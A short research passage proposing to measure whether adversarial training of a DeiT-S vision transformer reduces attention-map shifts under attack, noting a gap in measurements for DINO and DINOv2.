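A literature search found no measurement of how much any of these defences reduces the attention shift in DINO or DINOv2. For supervised models, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* provides a starting point by reporting correlations for an ordinary DeiT-S. Repeating that measurement on the adversarially trained DeiT-S, with a new attack computed on that model and random noise for comparison, would show whether its clearer maps also change less under attack.
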